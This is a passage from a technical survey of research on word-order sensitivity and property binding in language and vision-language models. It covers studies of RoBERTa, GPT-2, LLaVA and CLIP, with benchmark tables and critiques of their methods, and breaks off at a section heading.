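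Consider a model that compares every pair of words in a text and counts the identical pairs. For "the horse is eating the grass" it outputs 1, because "the" occurs twice, and it outputs 1 for any other arrangement of the same six words. Yet each word's contribution depends entirely on the others. Another "the" would raise the output by 2 here, by 1 in a text that has a single "the", and by nothing in a text that has none. The model is perfectly order-insensitive and consists of nothing but interactions. Order and interaction can in fact occur in any combination:

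| | Same output in any order | Output depends on order |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | sum of word scores | sum of word-and-position scores |
| With interactions | count of identical pairs | ordinary transformer |

The timing of the shuffle matters too, as it did when researchers replaced attention weights with averages. Shuffling at test time shows whether a trained network depends on order, while shuffling the training data shows how much a network can learn without it. A dispute about language models in 2021 and 2022 was largely about this difference.

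### Pretraining on scrambled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. They used books and Wikipedia, shuffling every sentence so that no word kept its place. They then fine-tuned the model on standard language tasks, using ordinary sentences. They also pretrained versions on shuffled text in which groups of two, three or four words stayed together, on ordinary text but without positional vectors, and on words drawn at random according to their frequency.

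The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tasks. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, MNLI whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2 whether a film review is positive. PAWS asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, so it should be hard to answer without word order.

| Pretraining | QNLI | MNLI | SST-2 | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
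| ordinary text | 92.5 | 86.1 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| groups of four words shuffled | 91.7 | 83.8 | 92.5 | 94.3 |
| single words shuffled | 89.1 | 82.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| ordinary text, no positional vectors | 77.6 | 63.4 | 83.2 | 57.2 |
| random words | 66.9 | 71.9 | 83.2 | 58.6 |
| none | 62.2 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling single words lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points on average across the tasks that used that measure. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a network which words occur together, and much less by teaching it syntax.

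The networks pretrained on shuffled sentences had positional vectors and were fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, so they could still learn to use word order during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues checked this by shuffling the fine-tuning sentences as well and testing on ordinary ones. Accuracy barely fell on QNLI and a duplicate-question task, but it fell noticeably on the others, especially PAWS, a small entailment task and grammaticality judgments. Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences had evidently taught the networks to use word order on tasks where it helped.

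They also call the version without positional vectors a "pure bag of words model", which is true only in the sense that it is insensitive to word order. Its twelve layers of attention let the words interact freely. Learning which words occur together involves learning about combinations of words, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the networks merely added up each word's separate contribution.

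Without fine-tuning, the damage was much greater. In one test, the network had to choose between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject, as in "the horses near the barn are". The ordinary network was right 91 per cent of the time and the shuffled one 59 per cent, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

### Guessing the order from the words

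Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) asked in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* how much information the order of a text adds to the words themselves. They used GPT-2 small, a language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. They gave it 50 tokens of context but withheld the order of the last few.

Seven tokens have 5,040 possible orders. GPT-2 can assign each order a probability, given the earlier text, and predict the token that follows it. Whitammer and colleagues combined these predictions in several ways.

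| Order of the last seven tokens | Next token correct | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| true order | 38.1% | 30.1 |
| all orders, weighted by their probability | 36.3% | 35.1 |
| most probable order only | 35.9% | 46.0 |
| all orders, weighted equally | 14.3% | 177.1 |

A bag of recent words predicts the next word almost as well as the ordered text, but only if GPT-2 first infers the order. The true order was the most probable of the 5,040 possible orders in 83 per cent of cases. That figure may be slightly too high, because the text came from a reconstruction of GPT-2's own training data. The finding mainly shows that one can usually guess English word order from the words. It also suggests that GPT-2 is sensitive to order, since accuracy collapsed when the model could not favour the likely orders.

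Longer texts have too many possible orders to try them all, so Whitammer and colleagues wrote a search procedure that cuts a sentence at three to five points, rearranges the pieces, and keeps the new version if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. They fine-tuned BERT, another model that learns by predicting hidden words, on ordinary text and used the procedure to unscramble its test sentences. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 83.7 per cent on the original sentences, 65.5 on the shuffled ones and 79.4 on the unscrambled ones. On QNLI the figures were 90.7, 74.8 and 86.4.

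Some guesses reverse who did what. A sentence about an essay by Mao that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin came back as one about an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered a thesis of Mao. Both versions are grammatical, and the bag of words doesn't determine who furthered whose thesis. For English sentences of fewer than 20 words, human raters judged more than half of the reconstructions to have the same or a similar meaning to the original. But an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about sentences whose meaning depends on word order.

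### Traces of order in the shuffled text

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, re-examined the networks that Sinha and colleagues had trained. They trained linear probes on each network's vectors for ordinary sentences, including one to predict which of two words came first. After 10,000 examples, this probe was right 80 per cent of the time for the ordinary network, 72 per cent for the one trained on shuffled text, and 50 per cent, which is chance level, for the one without positional vectors.

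This is weaker evidence of knowledge about English than it may seem. The position of each word is part of the network's input, so a probe could succeed if the network merely passed that information along. More telling is their account of how the shuffled text could have taught the network to use positions at all. They found three leaks:

- Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words and only then split them into fragments. If a tokenizer splits "grazing" into "graz" and "ing", the two fragments stay next to each other in the right order, which rewards attention to neighbouring positions.
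- Short sentences keep some of their original neighbours by chance. "I like cats" has only two rearrangements in which every word moves, "like cats I" and "cats I like", and each preserves a neighbouring pair.
- Some words are commoner in short sentences than in long ones. Late positions exist only in long sentences, so even thoroughly shuffled text contains a faint association between words and positions.

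They tested the last of these with small networks trained on randomly drawn words. The positional vectors showed a pattern when short and long sentences drew on different word frequencies, but not when all sentences drew on the same ones. Shuffling the fragments after splitting removes the first leak but not this one.

Ravishankar and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on harder tasks. COPA involves choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension, and WinoGrande tests the ability to work out what an ambiguous expression refers to. The ReCoRD figures are F1 scores and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

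| Task | Ordinary pretraining | Words shuffled | No positional vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ReCoRD | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

Shuffling barely lowered scores on COPA and one other task, but it lowered them by an average of 8.1 points on the rest. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing scores 50, shuffled pretraining removed more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. Ravishankar and colleagues explain this with the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out who "he" is, a reader must know who did the explaining, which only word order shows in English. The makers of ReCoRD and WinoGrande had also filtered out many questions that could be answered from word associations alone.

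Fine-tuning on ordinary sentences did not make up for these losses. The two papers are compatible because the standard tasks of 2021 required little knowledge of word order from pretraining, while some harder tasks required a lot.

### Syntax, scrambling and restoration in 2026

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) later used the vectors of BERT and the same shuffled RoBERTa to try to recover the grammatical links between words, such as the link from a verb to its object. Their probe transforms a network's vectors linearly so that words separated by few links lie close together, and then connects the words into a tree. It recovered 81.5% of the correct links from BERT's vectors, but at most 9.3% from the shuffled RoBERTa's.

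The second score is about what a random tree would get. A random tree over n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, which is 0.087 for a 23-word sentence, the average length in one section of the newspaper collection. Sinha and colleagues had reported much higher figures for the same network because they trained a parser on its vectors. That parser found 79 per cent of the links, but one trained on vectors from the network that had learned from random words found 80 per cent. Much of the accuracy must therefore have come from the parser.

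The gap between 0.093 and 0.815 still overstates the effect of shuffling, because BERT differs from RoBERTa in more than the order of its training text. The ordinary RoBERTa from the 2021 experiment would be a better comparison. The score of 0.093 is also oddly low, since connecting each word to the next would recover many links, and Ravishankar and colleagues could read word positions from this network fairly well with a linear probe.

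Shuffling words at test time can sharply reduce the accuracy of networks trained on ordinary text. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one word in each of about 300 sentences per language and had two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, predict it. Scrambling the sentence reduced accuracy by 91 to 98 per cent in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. XLM-R fell from 30.3 to 0.6 per cent in English and from 29.3 to 1.3 per cent in Russian, even though Russian marks the roles of nouns with endings and allows fairly free word order. Smaller changes, such as swapping words with their grammatical dependents, did less damage, leaving XLM-R with 7.9 per cent in English.

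This result is compatible with the small losses from shuffled pretraining. Feldman and colleagues required their models to predict the exact word, which is much harder than sorting a sentence into two or three classes, and the models had never been trained on scrambled text. They also point out that scrambling makes the input ill-formed. Some of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliar input rather than missing information about order. The same caveat applies to the random orders given to GPT-2 and BERT.

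Newer language models can also have trouble restoring a known order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test called OrderProbe from 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each expression has only one correct order, whereas a scrambled sentence can often be rearranged in several acceptable ways. Models are given every expression in all 23 wrong orders and must supply the correct order and the expression's meaning.

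Twelve models restored between 12 and 31 per cent of the expressions when asked directly, and between 13 and 62 per cent when told to reason first. Reasoning first raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20 to 62 per cent but made Qwen-3-8B slightly worse. People restored between 46.5 and 88.6 per cent, depending on the script. The models did much worse in Korean than in Chinese, probably because a single Chinese character usually has its own meaning and a Korean syllable often does not. All twelve models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

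The models often explained the meaning of an expression whose order they failed to restore. The test does not show whether this is bag-of-features behaviour, because a model could notice that the order is wrong without knowing the right one, and a model that ignored order entirely could score 100 per cent by recognising the four characters and recalling the expression from memory. In one case the characters stood for "city", "topple", "state" and "topple", an expression for great female beauty, and Qwen-3-8B explained it as the fall of a country and its cities. The model failed to recognise the expression as a whole, and ignoring order would not by itself cause that error.

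### Shuffling the pieces of an image

Models that answer questions about images appear less sensitive to order. In LLaVA 1.5, an open model of this kind, a vision encoder taken from CLIP turns the image into 576 vectors, called image tokens. A small network projects these into the vector space of a language model, which receives them together with the question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the image tokens just before they entered the language model.

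| Benchmark | Original order | Shuffled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions | 78.2 | 77.35 | −0.85 |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 87.3 | 87.10 | −0.20 |
| GQA, questions about objects and relations | 61.36 | 58.62 | −2.74 |
| CV-Bench 2D, including spatial relations | 56.59 | 56.26 | −0.33 |

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues averaged groups of image tokens to reduce their number from 576 to 256, 64, 16 and finally 1, and retrained the model each time. Even with a single token, accuracy on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D fell by at most 8.5 points. The researchers describe these results as a "bag-of-tokens" tendency.

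Neither experiment shows that the model adds up evidence from separate patches. The language model can compare image tokens with each other and with the question, whatever order the tokens come in. Shuffling them hardly affects LLaVA, yet LXMERT's losses under Hessel and Lee's projection showed that interactions between text and image help on VQAv2 and GQA. The single token is an average, but the encoder's attention layers let the patches influence one another before the averaging. Qi and colleagues retrained the compressed models, so the second experiment shows how little spatial detail the benchmarks require, though the original LLaVA may have used more.

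### Oversized image vectors

Qi and colleagues trace the indifference to the length of the image vectors. In their measurements, text vectors had lengths of about 0.3 to 1 on entering the language model, while image vectors had lengths of 10 to 1,000. The language model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which changes their direction but not their length. The attention score between a query q and a key k is

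score = |q| |k| cos(angle between them) / √d,

where d is the number of coordinates and the angle depends partly on the two positions. Very long image vectors would give very large scores and dominate the softmax. According to Qi and colleagues, the language model learns during training to scale these scores down so that it can still produce coherent text. The image tokens then receive little attention, and their positions have little influence on the output.

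The argument depends mostly on its last steps, because a key's length does not by itself weaken the effect of rotation. If a key gives a score of 1 at one position and 2 at another, a key ten times as long gives 10 and 20, so the difference due to position also grows tenfold. Language models of this family also rescale each vector to a standard length before computing queries and keys, which should remove much of the imbalance. Long vectors might still matter because each layer adds its output to a running vector, and a small addition hardly changes the direction of a very long one. The measured imbalance is real, but how it affects the model's behaviour is less certain.

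To fix this, Qi and colleagues rescaled the image vectors to the typical length of text vectors and retrained LLaVA with its original data and procedure. In a second version, they also supplied vectors from intermediate layers of the vision encoder, which preserve more local detail than the last layer. They tested both versions on existing benchmarks and on 3,000 questions about artificial images of two to six coloured shapes, such as whether the circle is below the square.

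| Questions | LLaVA 1.5 | Rescaled | Rescaled, with intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial images, all | 56.6 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| relative position, objects named by colour | 37.0 | 42.4 | 47.2 |
| relative position, objects named by shape | 34.4 | 32.8 | 40.8 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| VQAv2 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

Rescaling helped on most questions, which supports the idea that the imbalance does some harm. But on the artificial images, two thirds of the total gain came from the intermediate layers. Qi and colleagues suggest that these vectors already contain spatial detail, so the language model needs the tokens' positions less. If so, the best version improved at spatial questions without becoming more sensitive to token order. Shuffling the image tokens of the two repaired models would test this. If rescaling makes the language model use token order, shuffling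 should hurt performance more than it did before rescaling.

### What a shuffle can leave intact

A small drop in performance after shuffling is evidence that a model is insensitive to order only if the shuffle removed the order information. Shuffling LLaVA's image tokens may not remove it. A vision encoder can store each patch's position in its vector, as word-position pairs do for text, and there is good evidence that many encoders do so. Shuffling the vectors then changes their order in the input sequence but not the positions stored in them.

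The control is to shuffle the image patches before the encoder and leave the positional vectors in place. If the cuts follow the encoder's patch boundaries, shuffling creates no new edges inside a patch. Suppose shuffling after the encoder lowers the score by 1 point and shuffling before it lowers the score by 20. Then the tokens must have carried much of the layout in their content, and the model was using it. If both lower the score by about 1 point, either the model makes little use of layout or the benchmark hardly requires it. For text, the corresponding precaution is to shuffle after splitting words into fragments.

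A network may also infer the order from the elements alone. The horse-and-grass sentences are therefore a poor test if only the sensible one ever occurs. A good test needs pairs such as "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog", where both orders are plausible and equally common, and a question whose answer depends on the order. A system that receives only the bag must give the same answer to both, so it will be right half the time, however good it is at guessing. For images, the cup should be to the left of the plate as often as to the right.

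A model may also lose little accuracy after shuffling because the benchmark never needed order. One can check this by training an order-insensitive network on the same task and seeing whether it does worse than an ordinary one. On PAWS, RoBERTa without positional vectors scored 57 per cent and the ordinary version 94, so PAWS can show whether a network uses order. On SST-2 the same two networks scored 83 and 94, and an untrained network scored 82. A small loss after shuffling would therefore be much stronger evidence that a network ignores order on PAWS than on SST-2. The benchmarks on which LLaVA kept most of its accuracy with a single image token are probably closer to SST-2, and shuffling would be a stricter test on questions about the artificial shapes.

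Average accuracy can also hide a large effect of shuffling. If a model answers 782 of 1,000 questions correctly, and shuffling turns 50 right answers into wrong ones and 41 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only 0.9 points although at least 91 answers have changed. Counting changed answers, or measuring the change in the logits, avoids this problem. A network that passes all these controls is order-insensitive on the inputs tested. Testing whether it is also additive requires removing elements both one at a time and together.

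### A bag inside GPT-2

A network that uses order can nevertheless contain parts that form a bag. The first layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads, and six of them spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with weights that fade exponentially as the tokens get further away. For such a head, the weight on token i is approximately

pᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ pⱼ f(xⱼ),

where pᵢ depends only on the token's position, f(xᵢ) mostly on which token it is, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. If the p values sum to 1, they are the weights the head would assign to a text made of one repeated token.

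The denominator makes the tokens compete for attention, but with so many of them the competition nearly averages out. If tokens were independent and attention evenly spread over m of them, the variance of the denominator would be the variance of f divided by m. Suppose f has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 tokens, the denominator has a standard deviation of 0.07, and with 5 tokens 0.22. In GPT-2's six heads, it does stay close to the same value across quite different texts, once one fixes the current token and its position. Replacing it with a constant leaves

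head output ≈ Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ),

where u(x) is a fixed vector for each token. This is an additive model in which a token's contribution fades with distance. It is also nearly order-insensitive over short stretches. If the weight fell by a factor of e every 50 tokens, moving a word back by five places would reduce its contribution by only about 10 per cent.

Such a running bag is useful for recognising the kind of text being processed. Some neurons just after these heads respond to religious language, to Spanish, or to British rather than American usage, and one can predict their activity by adding up a fixed contribution from each recent token. The predictions usually fall on the correct side of a neuron's threshold, although individual values can be off by about 0.5. Part of the error probably comes from always treating the current token as "the".

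Of the other heads in the same layer, three attend mainly to the last five tokens and help to recognise fixed phrases, for which order matters. Two detect repeats by attending to earlier copies of the current token, which requires an interaction. The role of the twelfth is unclear. Later layers receive the outputs of all twelve heads, and GPT-2 small as a whole is sensitive to order. Its accuracy fell from 38 to 14 per cent when the last seven tokens came in random order.

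## Vision-language models that lose which property or role belongs to which object

A model can react to word order without using it to work out which words belong together. To match "the black jacket and the blue sky" with the right photograph, a model has to detect a jacket, a sky, something black and something blue, and also represent that the jacket is the black one. Representing which property or role belongs to which element is called binding.

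Researchers usually measure binding with a swap test. They take a correct caption and exchange two properties or two roles. For example, "the black jacket and the blue sky" becomes "the blue jacket and the black sky", and "the dog is behind the tree" becomes "the tree is behind the dog". The model then has to choose the caption that fits the image. Both captions contain the same words, so a model that only counts words has to guess and is right half the time. Changing "black" to "green" instead would make the test much easier, because the two captions would contain different words.

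A model can fail the swap test without being additive, because a model that ignores word order can still use interactions between words. Papers on this subject use "bag of words" more loosely to mean a model that ignores how words are arranged, and they seldom test for additivity.

### Swapped captions in the ARO benchmark

CLIP, the model most often tested in this way, has one network for images and another for captions. Each network turns its input into a single vector, and the matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. CLIP is trained contrastively on batches of N images and their N captions. It computes all N² cosines and learns to give each image's own caption the highest probability in a softmax over the captions, and each caption's own image the highest probability in a softmax over the images. The image and caption interact only through the final cosine, so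 binding can affect the score only if both vectors encode it in compatible form.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a swap test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs with labelled objects, properties and relations. ARO has 23,937 cases with swapped roles, covering 48 relations, and 28,748 with swapped properties. Each photograph is cropped to the smallest rectangle containing both objects, and the captions follow fixed templates. In another task, the model must choose between a caption from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and four versions of it with the words reordered. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for CLIP and three other models that match images with text.

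| Model | Swapped roles | Swapped properties | Reordered captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46 |
| BLIP | 59 | 88 | 32 |
| X-VLM | 73 | 87 | 36 |
| Flava | 24 | 73 | 4 |
| guessing | 50 | 50 | 20 |

CLIP is not far above guessing when the properties or roles of two objects are swapped. BLIP does well with properties and badly with roles, so a model can bind properties to objects without binding roles to them.

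Flava and BLIP respond to word order, but in a way that has little to do with the image. Flava's score of 24 per cent means it chose the wrong caption about three times out of four, which requires distinguishing two captions that a bag of words would treat as identical. BLIP likewise gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81 per cent for a picture of a horse eating grass, where a word count would have given 50.

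The scores for roles are averages over relations, so a relation with ten cases counts as much as one with thousands. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 65 per cent of the cases (15,482), and all the models in the table scored between 49 and 52 per cent on them. Garg and Shani (2026) counted every case equally in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, and the same version of CLIP scored 51.8 per cent.

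### Finding the right caption from shuffled words

Models with such weak binding had still done well on the usual benchmark, retrieval, in which a model searches a large collection for the caption that belongs to an image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used this benchmark for their shuffled-caption experiment. In a second version, they left the captions intact but cut every image into nine pieces and rearranged them. The table shows the percentage of images for which the top-ranked caption was correct, on COCO and on Flickr30k, a similar collection.

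| | Original | Words shuffled | Image pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, COCO | 50.3 | 34.1 | 28.4 |
| BLIP, COCO | 81.4 | 69.0 | 59.4 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 78.4 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 97.2 | 90.2 | 87.5 |

The description of these losses as marginal fits BLIP on Flickr30k, but CLIP lost about a third of its correct matches on COCO when the words in the captions were in random order. It still found the right caption for a third of 5,000 images. Few captions in such a collection contain the same words, so a list of words is often enough to pick out the right one. A good retrieval score is therefore weak evidence of binding.

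Two milder kinds of shuffling suggest why CLIP's score fell. One rearranges only the nouns and adjectives, which gives objects the wrong properties and roles. The other rearranges all the other words, which makes the sentence odd but leaves the nouns and adjectives in place. On COCO, these lowered CLIP's score from 50.3 per cent to 42.0 and 41.5 per cent respectively. Because the two drops were almost the same, much of the loss may reflect unfamiliar text rather than lost binding. BLIP's score fell by 10.4 points when the nouns and adjectives moved and by only 4.7 when the other words did, which is consistent with its better score on swapped properties.

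### Training on swapped captions

One remedy for a collection with few captions that differ only in word order is to add some. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO. A program swapped nouns, adjectives or phrases in each caption, so that "a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water" became "a zebra eating grass and a horse drinking water". These wrong captions, known as hard negatives, were added to each batch of N images, so the model had to match each image against 2N captions instead of N. The batches also included photographs with very similar CLIP vectors.

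NegCLIP scored 81 per cent on swapped roles, up from 59 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same photographs without hard negatives raised the score only to 63. On swapped properties, the score rose from 62 to 71 with hard negatives and to 65 without them. On reordered captions, it rose from 46 to 86 with hard negatives but fell to 36 without them.

The results for single relations are less encouraging. NegCLIP remained at exactly 50 per cent on "to the left of" and "to the right of". These two relations make up 65 per cent of the cases, so a perfect score on all the others would give an average of only 68 per cent if every case counted equally. NegCLIP's score fell from 56 to 29 per cent on "behind" but rose from 54 to 75 per cent on "in front of". It may have learned to score captions higher when they mention the more prominent object first, an order that is usually right for "in front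 of" and wrong for "behind". Ordinary fine-tuning produced nearly the same shift, so this bias probably came from COCO's captions and not from the hard negatives.

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, objected more generally that a program that swaps words produces many captions nobody would write, such as "the grass is eating the horse", which is wrong for almost any image. They had two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar, each choose the better caption. These models beat 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten tasks from earlier benchmarks, including ARO.

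SugarCrepe, their replacement, has 7,512 cases. ChatGPT wrote fluent and sensible wrong captions, and people removed those that happened to fit the image. The researchers then discarded cases until the two text-only models scored the wrong caption higher as often, and by as much, as the right one. Both models now score about 50 per cent, although a different text-only model might still pick up clues that these two do not.

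They also used the older, rule-based methods to build a comparison set from the same photographs. The table shows the percentage of swapped-caption tests that the same version of CLIP got right in each set.

| | Swapped by rule | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| fine-tuned on ordinary captions | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| people | 100 | 99.5 |

Hard negatives added more than 25 points over ordinary fine-tuning on rule-based swaps, but 4.5 points on SugarCrepe's swaps. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had mostly learned to recognise the artificial captions. Larger versions of CLIP did not solve the problem. The best of the 17 models detected a replaced object in 97 per cent of cases, but none exceeded 68 per cent on swapped objects or 75 per cent on swapped properties.

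*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) introduced MACCO, a newer repair that uses no wrong captions. MACCO hides the words for a relation or property and trains the network to reconstruct them from the image and the rest of the caption. It also hides the matching regions of the image and reconstructs those with the help of the full caption. The reconstruction parts are needed only during training, so the finished model works exactly like CLIP.

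MACCO raised CLIP's score on ARO's swapped-role test from 58.7 to 73.1 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 64.3. But on What's Up, which tests spatial relations between two objects, CLIP with MACCO scored 43.2 per cent, compared with 41.8 for CLIP alone and 41.7 for guessing. ARO's captions contain textual clues to the right answer, so a model can improve on ARO without getting better at recognising where things are.

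### Reading colours from CLIP's vectors

CLIP could fail a swap test because its vectors don't record which object has which property, or because the image and text vectors each record it in a form that the cosine cannot compare. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested these explanations on artificial images of two coloured objects. One set, in the style of the CLEVR dataset, showed cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. Two others, PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, showed animals.

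When CLIP had to choose between captions such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere", it was right 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on the three sets. Linear probes trained separately on the image vectors and text vectors did much better at naming the colour of one kind of object, such as the cube. On combinations of two coloured objects absent from their training data, they were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and 99% to 100% for text.

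They compare these figures with 0.12, the chance of guessing one colour out of eight. That baseline is too low, because even a bag would reveal which two colours are present. In an eighth of the CLEVR-style scenes, both objects have the same colour and the answer is certain. In the rest, a probe could pick one of the two colours at random. It would then be right in

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 0.56

of cases without any information about binding. CLIP's 0.96 for images from this set is still far above that.

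As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained randomly initialised encoders of CLIP's design only to report which colours were present, a task that never requires linking a colour to an object. Probes on the resulting vectors scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. The researchers take the gap between these scores and CLIP's as confirmation that a bag of features lacks the structure needed for binding.

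The control also weakens their case. Training on colour counts didn't require the encoder to preserve binding in its text vectors, yet a probe could still recover much of it. As with the probes for word order in RoBERTa, the network may have passed on the word positions in its input. A perfect probe score on CLIP's text vectors therefore doesn't show that CLIP learned to bind, since the control already reaches 0.85. The evidence is stronger for images, where the two scores are further apart, at 0.66 and 0.96.

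As the number of objects grew, the probes' scores on images fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while their scores on text stayed above 0.8 for scenes of up to ten objects. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects, whereas matching the images with suitable captions did no better than guessing.

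A model can in principle solve that search without binding. Ten green spheres and ten red cubes contain ten red things and ten cubes, and adding a red sphere makes eleven red things but still ten cubes. A linear classifier can detect the sphere by subtracting one count from the other, if the vector contains exact counts. CLIP probably doesn't count 35 objects that precisely, so the result is still evidence of binding, though weaker evidence than the colour probes provide.

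### Matching through a linear map

If both vectors contain the binding in different forms, translating one form into the other should repair the matching. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text vector by a learned matrix A before comparing it with the image vector:

score = image vector · (A × text vector).

This method, LABCLIP, trains the matrix contrastively, with swapped captions as hard negatives. The table shows how often the model chose the right caption for new combinations of coloured objects.

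| Images | CLIP | With the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR style | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The matrix result is better evidence than the probes, because the matrix uses the binding information to match images with text. A matrix can only recombine what the text vector already contains, so the bindings must have been there. On photographs, a matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy on ARO's swapped roles from 63 to 82 per cent and on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62 to 74 per cent, about the same as NegCLIP. It also lowered ImageNet classification accuracy from 56 to 46 per cent.

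The repair does not extend to combinations of colour and object that were absent from the matrix's training data. On an earlier dataset in which some pairs, such as a brown cube, were missing from the training scenes, it succeeded in 1.29 per cent of cases. With the same data split so that every pair appeared in training, it succeeded in 94.3 per cent.

One explanation is that CLIP's vectors contain something like a separate code for each coloured object. The matrix would then have to learn the translation of "brown cube" as a unit, from examples. A sum of such codes would distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere, but it would still be a kind of bag whose elements are whole coloured objects. A relational model should also handle pairs it has not seen before.

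Training on properties did not improve performance on spatial relations. On the What's Up benchmark, a matrix trained with swapped nouns and adjectives scored 0.31, the same as CLIP. A matrix trained on spatial examples scored 0.54, so the vectors contain some usable spatial information.

### A relation word that fades from the text vector

Garg and Shani looked more closely at how CLIP's text encoder handles relations. They used Visual Genome to build CASP-VL, which contains 1,491 captions with one spatial relation changed and 2,400 with one colour changed. Most captions have five short sentences. An edit might change "A cup is on a table" to "A cup is beneath a table" and leave the other four sentences as they were.

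Their score, EICS, measures whether a text vector follows such a change. They train a linear probe to name the relation (or colour) in the original captions only, apply it to edited captions from other images, and compute

EICS = share of edited captions for which the probe names the new label − 1/number of labels.

With 16 relations, random guessing has an accuracy of 0.0625. If the probe predicts the new relation for 0.1325 of the edited captions, EICS is 0.1325 − 0.0625 = 0.070. The highest possible score is 1 − 0.0625, or about 0.938. Training the same probe on word counts shows how well the relation can be predicted from the words alone.

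| What the probe receives | Colours | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's pooled text vector | 0.312 | 0.070 |
| average over all tokens | 0.309 | 0.093 |
| the edited word's own tokens | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| word counts | 0.332 | 0.372 |
| highest possible score | 0.917 | 0.938 |

CLIP's pooled vector keeps nearly as much information about colours as word counts do, but less than a fifth as much about relations. The relation word can be read almost perfectly from its own position in the last layer, but most of that information is lost when the encoder summarises the caption. Reading a word from its own tokens is easy, though, and Garg and Shani do not treat it as evidence that the encoder represents a relation between two objects.

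The edit replaces one word with another, which would change a bag of words. CLIP's vector does worse than a bag of words here, so this is a different failure from behaving like one. Other models had the same weakness. SigLIP, which also encodes images and text separately, scored 0.038 on relations, and LLaVA scored 0.115 when given the captions with a blank grey image.

Much of the loss comes from the length of the captions. Five sentences can contain five relations, and the probe gets no information about which one the researchers edited, so even word counts score only 0.372. When the researchers kept only the edited sentence, word counts reached the maximum of 0.938 and CLIP reached 0.487. CLIP then kept 52 per cent of the information that word counts contained about relations, against 98 per cent for colours. With short descriptions written by people, it kept 31 per cent for relations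 and 97 per cent for colours. The gap between colours and relations is therefore real, but the most striking figure, 0.070, is partly a result of encoding five sentences in one vector.

Garg and Shani also ran a swap test on the text vectors. They wrote 1,280 sentences such as "cat on mat", swapped the two objects in each, and trained a probe to tell the original sentences from the swapped ones. The probe was right on 57.4 per cent of new sentences, whereas one using only word counts would score exactly 50. They suggest that even this result may partly reflect plausibility, because the original order usually describes the more likely scene, such as a cup on a table rather than a table on a cup.

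A probe could also fail even on a vector that recorded both roles perfectly, because nothing in "the dog is behind the cat" shows whether it is an original sentence or a swapped one. A fairer probe would have to predict which object is behind, just as the colour probes had to predict the colour of the cube.

### Readable bindings and usable ones

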